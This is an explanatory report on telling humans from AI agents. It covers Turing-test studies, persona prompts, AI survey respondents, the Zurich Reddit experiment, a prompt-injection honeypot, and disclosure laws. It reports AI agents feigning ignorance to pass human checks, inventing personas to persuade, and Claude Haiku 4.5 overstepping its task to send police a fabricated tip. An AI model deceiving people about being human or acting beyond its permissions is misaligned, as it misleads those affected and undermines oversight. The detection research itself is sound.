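The persona reduced both language models' accuracy to near chance, though they still did better than the people who had held the conversations. It hardly affected GPTZero, which estimates how likely a language model would be to produce each word. Slang and missing full stops apparently did little to change the pattern of these probabilities, which people and general-purpose language models mostly failed to detect.

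GPTZero identified ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA's replies are often absurd, but they lack the patterns that language models leave in text. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

These results may overstate how well machine judges perform. The best of them were newer than the models they judged, and may have been trained on text by those models. The transcripts also contain only one kind of persona. A machine judge that recognizes GPT-4.5 posing as a teenager could do worse with a 2026 model using a different persona.

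### Asking the questions or reading the answers

Judges in the story experiment couldn't ask questions, so it can't show what questioning adds. *Judging the Judges* partly answers this. Rathi and colleagues had 111 students play 616 two-party games. The machines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which used one of nine prompts. Another 50 students from the same university each read 50 of the transcripts and gave verdicts. The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o.

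| Judge | Machines recognized | Humans recognized | All verdicts right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 60% | 71% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Later readers | 53% | 73% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 92% | 49% | 0.73 |

Here d′ compares how often judges caught machines with how often they wrongly flagged humans. These judges saw one conversation at a time, so their d′ values are not comparable with those in the story experiment.

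The interrogators' lead over the readers was too small to be statistically significant, even though interrogators could follow up on suspicious replies and see how long each reply took. They may also have paid more attention because they were taking part. In an earlier version of the study, interrogators led by 16 points, but the two groups came from different populations. That difference may have contributed more to the lead than the chance to ask questions did.

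Rathi and colleagues offer two explanations for the small lead. Interrogators may not have known which questions would expose a machine, or the machine may have been good enough to withstand their questions. The comparison does not show that questions are useless, because the readers also saw the replies to them. Measuring the value of the questions would require readers to also judge transcripts of ordinary chats, in which nobody was trying to identify a machine.

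The most successful persona prompt told GPT-4o to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. Readers judged it human 84% of the time, a higher rate than for real humans. This result matters on public forums, where many more people read a conversation than take part in it. Readers did not accept every machine so readily. They judged GPT-4o human only 30% of the time when its prompt just told it to persuade the interrogator that it was human, and ELIZA 12% of the time.

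### Why GPT-4o did worse than people

GPT-4o showed some ability to tell humans from machines, although it scored only 49%. Rathi and colleagues conclude that it was less sensitive to the difference than people were, but its score also suffered badly because it called 81% of the witnesses human when 64% of them were machines. With equal numbers of humans and machines, the same recognition rates would have given it 58.5%, compared with 63% for the readers.

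GPT-4o's d′ was also about the same as the readers'. When it called a witness a machine, the likelihood ratio was about 3, compared with about 2 for both groups of people. It may therefore have detected much the same differences as people did, but needed stronger evidence to call a witness a machine.

GPT-4o is still not a useful detector. Many of the machines it recognized were probably ELIZA, which it identified 84% of the time. It called the best GPT-4o persona a machine in only 5% of cases, and real humans in 8%. Human readers called the persona a machine in 16% of cases, and real humans in 27%. For both GPT-4o and the readers, a verdict of "machine" was slight evidence that the witness was a human rather than this persona, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6.

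### Classifiers in 72,191 tests

A much larger study compared people with simpler machine judges. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a project the team had earlier described in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks. The three language tasks were captions, word associations and conversation. In the other three, participants named the main colour of a picture, listed the objects in it, or looked around it while a device tracked their eyes. The AI agents had to produce similar responses, including a plausible path for the eyes. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges gave verdicts in 72,191 tests.

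Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, fairly simple programs that learn a dividing line between two kinds of example. They generally did better than people. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, gives some of the figures.

| Material | People: machines recognized | AI judges: machines recognized | AI judges: humans recognized |
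|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of objects | 63% | 72% | 90% |
| Eye movements | 50% | 80% | 79% |

For the lists of objects, the AI judges wrongly flagged 10% of the human responses, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7. Human judges were much less useful with written conversation, where they recognized 47% of the machine responses and 66% of the human ones, a ratio of 1.4. Their ratio for picture captions was about the same.

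Most of these tests involved a single response or a finished conversation, but Zhang and colleagues also built an app in which judges could question a human and GPT-3.5 Turbo directly. The judges were right in all ten conversations, which would happen by guessing only about once in 1,000 attempts. They asked about personal experiences, family and feelings, and refusals to answer sometimes identified the model. Typing speed and message length also helped.

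The advantage of live questioning in this test depended on a model that was easy to identify. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3 70B after disabling its safeguards, the judges were no longer always right. The follow-up had 28 participants and 188 tests. Without safeguards, the model was less likely to refuse a question, so the judges probably lost one of their clearest clues. The change of model may also have mattered.

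### Why machine judges succeed in one study and fail in another

*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reported on a study in which seven chatbots tried to tell humans from AIs. They identified only three AI participants across 98 tests, or about 3% if each test included one AI. GPT-5 succeeded on the story answers, and the difference may be due to test conditions, which can greatly change a machine judge's score.

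| Machine judge | What it saw | Disguise | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in Zhao and colleagues | Two written answers | None | About 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Hager and colleagues | Two conversations | No persona | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Hager and colleagues | Two conversations | Persona | 59% |
| GPT-4o, in Rathi and colleagues | One conversation | Varied | 49% |

Showing a judge both texts prevents bias towards one verdict, as in any three-party test, and provides more evidence. GPTZero classified 77% of the San Diego conversations correctly when it judged them one at a time, but picked the human in 89% of pairs. Signal detection theory, the source of d′, predicts much of this improvement. For an unbiased judge, 77% accuracy on single texts corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. Comparing two texts doubles the average margin between a right and a wrong verdict but increases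 random variation only by a factor of √2, so the expected accuracy on pairs is Φ(1.5/√2), or about 86%.

Scores on pairs overstate how well a judge would do with a single suspicious account. GPTZero's 77% is the more relevant figure for that case.

Machines that judge one conversation at a time are often biased towards one verdict. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models on recordings of spoken dialogue. The models averaged 45% accuracy, against 73% for people, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models called most of the dialogues human, while another leaned heavily towards "machine". The seven chatbots may also have been reluctant to call a participant an AI, but the count of three is not enough to tell, because it leaves out how many humans they called AIs. A judge that rarely answers "machine" will identify few machines, even if it can rank the witnesses quite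 well from most to least human-like.

Newer GPT models were also better judges of the San Diego transcripts, which allow a direct comparison because every judge read the same text. GPT-3.5 was right in 40% of the pairs, GPT-4 in 48%, GPT-5.1 in 68% and GPT-5.5 in 76%. Smaller models did worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 below 50%. Extra reasoning made little difference to the best judge, Opus 4.6, which scored 77.9% with its reasoning set to maximum and 77.6% with none.

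The persona lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by 37 percentage points, a larger effect than that of the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5 did not face a disguised model in the story experiment, so its success there is a poor guide to how it would do against a model with a good persona.

It is less clear whether machines judge worse in live conversations than from transcripts. In the live group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, the AI participants judged poorly, consistently calling too many others human, while people were fairly accurate. But some of the models were small, such as gpt-oss-20b, and the judges did not face a forced choice between one human and one machine. The AI participants' poor results could come from the live setting, the small models or the lack of a forced choice. A live judge can choose its own questions, but may have to keep up a conversation while looking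 for clues.

Longer transcripts do not reliably help judges either. GPT-4o judged longer transcripts less accurately in Rathi and colleagues' study, and Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between length and accuracy. A long conversation may contain more clues, but it also gives a well-prompted model more chances to develop its persona.

### Can people learn to judge better?

The 50 students in Rathi and colleagues' study did not get better at telling humans from language models over the course of 50 transcripts. Nobody told them whether their verdicts were right until the end, so they could not learn which clues had misled them. Their knowledge of language models and experience of using them did not predict their accuracy either.

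Feedback may help human judges, but the evidence is limited. On the public San Diego website, which revealed the witness's identity after every game, players with more experience were more accurate, although this may be because better players kept playing for longer. Zhang and colleagues tested feedback on their picture tasks, then retrained their classifiers on only as many examples as the people had seen. With equal practice, people beat the classifier at judging colour descriptions, but the classifier still did better with lists of objects and eye movements. Some of the machine judges' advantage in the main study may therefore have come from extra training. The experiment does not show how much feedback would help with conversation.

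In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better than others at identifying GPT-5's answer. Like the statistical model, they relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length. But they were no better at identifying the human answer, and they had no advantage in either task with GPT-4. Participants had chosen how much to use chatbots, so something other than practice could explain the difference.

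A short course could teach the same clues directly. People start from 55% to 65%, and a reader who applied the clues perfectly to GPT-5's undisguised answers might reach roughly the statistical model's 92.5%. But such lessons can go out of date quickly. A student who learned from GPT-4 that the longer answer comes from the machine would gain almost nothing from that rule with GPT-5, and one who learned to look for careful punctuation would be easily fooled by a model that never uses full stops.

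A fair test of training would therefore have to use a model and a persona that readers had not seen in practice. Researchers could randomly give some readers the correct answer after each practice pair and let others practise without it, then test everyone on the new material. Improvement there would suggest a more general skill than recognizing the personas used in practice. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 360 independent judgements in each group, and more if each reader gave several.

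## Finding undeclared AI agents in surveys, forums and computer networks

In the Turing tests, everyone knew that a partner might be a machine. People who run a survey, join a forum or look after a server usually get no such warning, so they may never ask a covert AI agent, one that doesn't disclose that it is an AI, whether it is human. If they do ask, most of the accounts they question may belong to people.

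### An AI respondent in online surveys

Survey researchers have long used attention checks to catch bored people and crude programs. These are questions that any careful reader can answer, such as one that says to choose a particular option. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tried 20 of these checks on an AI respondent running on OpenAI's o4-mini. He repeated each check 300 times, with a new American persona each time. He also tried questions intended to expose a machine.

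| Challenge | What the AI respondent did |
|---|---|
| 20 attention checks | Passed 99.8% |
| Claims that are impossible or very rare, such as having visited the moon | Never made one |
| Six tasks that are easy for models but too hard for most people | Declined 97.7% |
| "If you are human", type 17; if a language model, type the first digits of pi | Typed 17 every time |

The machine in the first row made ten mistakes in 6,000 answers. Suppose that 5% of people fail an attention check because they are tired or in a hurry. A person would then be about 30 times as likely to fail as the machine, so discarding everyone who fails would remove some people and almost always leave the machine in the sample.

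On the tasks in the third row, the respondent usually feigned ignorance. It never tried to recite the US Constitution or write a program in FORTRAN, an old programming language. It attempted a calculus problem most often, but still declined 88% of the time.

The agent was less convincing on state capitals, naming 75% of them correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. Its score varied with the persona, from 30% for people who had not finished high school to 95.5% for those with a postgraduate degree. A researcher might therefore notice too much knowledge across a whole group of respondents, but correct answers from one well-educated respondent would be weak evidence that the respondent was an AI.

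Westwood did not give the same questions to a large group of people, so his study does not measure how often humans would be mistaken for machines. To save time, he also collected most of the answers directly from the model instead of having it work through the survey pages. The pass rates therefore show that the model's answers were good enough, but not that a survey company would have missed every other sign of a machine.

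Even a few such respondents could change a poll's result. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents who all favoured one candidate would have changed which candidate was ahead. He estimates that an AI agent can complete a survey for about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50, so people also have a financial reason to use such agents.

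The direct question in the last row can still catch undisguised agents. Xu and Malkin found that the commercial browser agents they tested often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that were not meant for them, so they recommend asking openly about AI use. Asking takes little effort and gives honest respondents a chance to admit using AI, but a persona prompt is enough to defeat the question.

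### Replies from survey firms and later studies

Some survey firms accepted Westwood's result but thought the problem could be solved. Verasight published *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) the same month and agreed that researchers could get biased results without knowing it.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues were more critical in *Reply to Westwood* (2026). They distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that survives by itself in a survey company's pool of participants. In their view, Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey. To keep earning money on a platform such as Prolific, an agent would also need a believable account history and have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys.

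This is a fair limit on what Westwood showed, and he acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected for a survey. But it gives little reason to rely on questions, because the defences that Rothschild and colleagues describe mostly depend on account records. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is weaker, because he states in his manuscript that he published the code for generating answers and held back only the scripts for submitting them, to prevent misuse.

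Rothschild and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study with similar ties, which found that chatbots were not yet doing so. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise the company, but Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who studies survey fraud and was not involved, called the analysis "rigorous".

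Agents have become cheaper to run. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested them on a survey with 18 checks, including two measures of timing, and ran each version of the agent 40 times. The checks ranged from those meant to catch people who use a model for a few answers to those meant to catch agents that complete the whole survey. Forty runs are enough to identify a check that catches most agents, but too few to measure precisely how often an agent fails a check it usually passes. Even a check that caught none of the 40 could have a true detection rate of about 7%.

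Nobody has a reliable figure for how many survey respondents are covert agents. Westwood does not claim that they dominate surveys, and he doubts that anyone will be able to count them exactly, because the successful ones leave no obvious trace. He cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI on open-ended questions, but those were people getting help from AI rather than covert agents.

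### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The team wanted to know whether the comments could change people's minds. It posted more than 1,700 of them, according to the Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

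Some comments relied on invented experiences. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them as a "disclosure step" in the study (Ho, 2025). According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some members may have been suspicious without saying so, and the researchers, who read each comment before posting it, may have removed some of the strangest ones. The experiment therefore shows that AI text with human supervision can go unchallenged on a busy forum for months, but not how often members would have recognized the accounts if asked to try.

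The setting also discouraged questions. Members of r/changemyview expect to discuss the argument in a comment, and few people would ask someone who describes a sexual assault to prove that it happened. Doubting a real survivor can do harm, a risk that interrogators in laboratory tests don't face when they doubt a witness.

The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members about the experiment in late April 2025. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" and said it was making formal legal demands against the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. But they argued that the subject was important enough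 to justify breaking the rule, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They later decided not to publish their results.

### A decoy server for AI intruders

On a computer network, the owner can set up a test before any visitor arrives. A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a poorly protected computer and lets its owner watch how intruders behave. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, built to find intruders run by language models.

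The decoy contains messages that tell any language model reading them to do something extra. If the visitor complies, the decoy asks it to reveal its original instructions. Software also measures how quickly the visitor responds. Reworr and Volkov assume that an ordinary attack program can't answer a question meant for a human, and that a curious person who plays along can't answer as fast as a language model. A visitor that responds sensibly and almost at once is therefore probably an AI agent.

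In about three months, the decoy logged 8,130,731 attacks and identified eight possible AI agents. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that the total had passed 11 million. There were still eight suspects, two of which Palisade had confirmed as agents.

Palisade found eight suspects in 8.1 million attacks, or about one in a million. If its test had wrongly flagged one ordinary attack in 100,000, it would have produced about 81 false alarms, ten times the number of suspects it found. Finding something this rare requires an extremely low false-alarm rate, which is why Palisade combined two kinds of evidence.

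The count probably missed some agents, because the decoy could identify only those that followed the planted message. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a later paper on identifying the models behind such attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Agents can also learn to recognize decoys. One attack agent correctly identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. If a decoy like Palisade's catches few agents today, either few are attacking or most have learned to ignore the planted message, and the count alone could fit both explanations.

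### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The owner of a website form may have no chance to question the sender. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used such a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in a report on its models' unintended actions.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts, entering personal data or making purchases, but not submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

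A detective on the phone could have exposed this by asking what the person looked like, but the form accepted the message without asking anything. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, but the spam label did not reveal that an AI had written it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

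Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal. The company also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. But a police force can't rely on every developer to check its own records. It could call people back before acting on their tips, but anonymous tip lines exist partly because some witnesses are afraid to leave a number.

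### Why most accusations can be wrong

Suppose 2% of a forum's 10,000 accounts are bots. A moderator questions every account and does as well as the players of "Human or Not?", who recognized 60% of bots and wrongly flagged 27% of humans. She flags 120 of the 200 bots, but also 2,646 of the 9,800 humans, so only about 4% of the accounts she flags are bots.

Most of her accusations are wrong because machines are so rare. If she questioned only accounts that other members had reported, and a fifth of those were machines, about 36% of her accusations would be right.

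She could also repeat the check. The table shows what would happen if each check caught 60% of machines and wrongly flagged 27% of people, and if failing one check did not make an account more likely to fail the next.

| Rule for accusing an account | Machines accused | People accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one check | 120 | 2,646 | 4% |
| Fails both of two checks | 72 | 714 | 9% |
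| Fails all of five checks | 16 | 14 | 53% |
| Fails at least 12 of 20 checks | 119 | 19 | 86% |

Requiring an account to fail every check protects people but misses most machines. With 20 checks, the average machine would fail 12 and the average person about five, so the moderator could catch as many machines as before while accusing only 19 people.

In practice, repeated checks of the same participant are unlikely to be independent. Someone who seems stiff and formal in one conversation will probably seem so in the next, and a person who writes in a second language does so every time. A model whose persona prompt helps it handle one personal question well is also likely to handle others well. In the San Diego games, interrogators could not reliably tell the models from people even when they had fifteen minutes.

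Suppose that 5% of the people on the forum fail every check because of how they write. The others fail 23% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 27%. With the 20-check rule, the moderator would wrongly accuse about 494 people, and only 19% of her accusations would be right. More checks of the same kind could not solve this. Even if she caught all 200 machines, she would also accuse the 490 people who always fail, so at least 71% of her accusations would be wrong.

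This example overstates how well the moderator would do, because it still treats the machines' results as independent from one question to the next. If half of the machines had a persona that passed nearly every check, she would miss those however many questions she asked. A different kind of evidence, such as account records or a personhood credential, would help her more than another question of the same kind.

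### The people who are accused

A survey worker who is falsely accused can lose payment or an account. A forum member may be banned, or have a true story dismissed as machine-made. An innocent person may also have no good way to respond, because a language model could write a puzzled reply, an angry one or a patient explanation.

Westwood warns that harder language and logic checks could exclude people with less education, non-native speakers and people who put less effort into surveys. Excluding them is unfair and can bias the results. In the example, removing the 119 machines would also remove 494 people, or about four people for every machine.

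Earlier searches for bots sometimes mistook people for machines. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, of the survey company CloudResearch, says that suspected bots often turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. Many were pretending to qualify for surveys to earn money. A researcher studying Americans would have good reason to exclude them for lying about where they lived, but calling them bots could lead the researcher to choose the wrong defence.

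The harm also depends on what follows the accusation. A moderator who privately asks a flagged member for more evidence can correct a mistake without forcing the member to defend themselves in public, as announcing a ban would. She can also consider what the account has done. Posting hundreds of advertisements a day breaks most forums' rules, so she can remove an account that does this without deciding whether it is human.

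### Laws that require disclosure

A law can require machines to identify themselves instead of leaving people to detect them. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has done this since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide AI systems that talk directly with people must design them so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. For systems already on the market before August, the marking rule has applied since December 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

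Deployers, the organizations and professionals who use AI systems, have a separate duty to label deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label such text if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also exclude platforms that only pass on other people's content, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

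These rules fit a company's customer-service chatbot better than the cases above. The duty to inform people applies to a "genuine two-way exchange" in which the AI communicates with a person directly. An agent that fills in a survey or a police form may not be engaged in one. The Zurich researchers reviewed the AI's comments and posted them, so they might count as human intermediaries. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and courts may read the Act differently. Police may use some AI systems without disclosing them, but a chatbot that takes crime tips from the public must identify itself. An AI that sends a tip through a form, as in the Philadelphia case, may not have to.

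California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids misleading someone in California about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law. The law usually wouldn't cover an undeclared bot that argues about other subjects on a forum.

Several newer state laws cover businesses and companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or emotional support:

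- **Utah** passed a law in 2024, and narrowed it in 2025, that requires businesses using generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asks.
- **Maine** passed a law in 2025 that forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they disclose it.
- **New York** has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to remind users that they are not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in long ones.
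- **California** has required operators of companion chatbots since January 2026 to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human.

Utah's rule gives legal force to the simplest conversational test, asking "are you a bot?" A company that wants to stay in business has good reason to make its chatbot answer truthfully, but a swindler who is already committing fraud has much less reason to comply. Authorities would also have to notice the bot and find its operator before they could fine anyone, and the operator may be abroad or privately running a model that anyone can download.

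Disclosure laws can still reduce the number of undeclared machines. If half of the 200 machines on the moderator's forum began to identify themselves, she would have 100 left to find. But those would belong to operators who ignored the law, and they would be mixed in with 9,800 people. If she questioned each unlabelled account once, with the same skill as before, about 2% of her accusations would be right, down from 4%.
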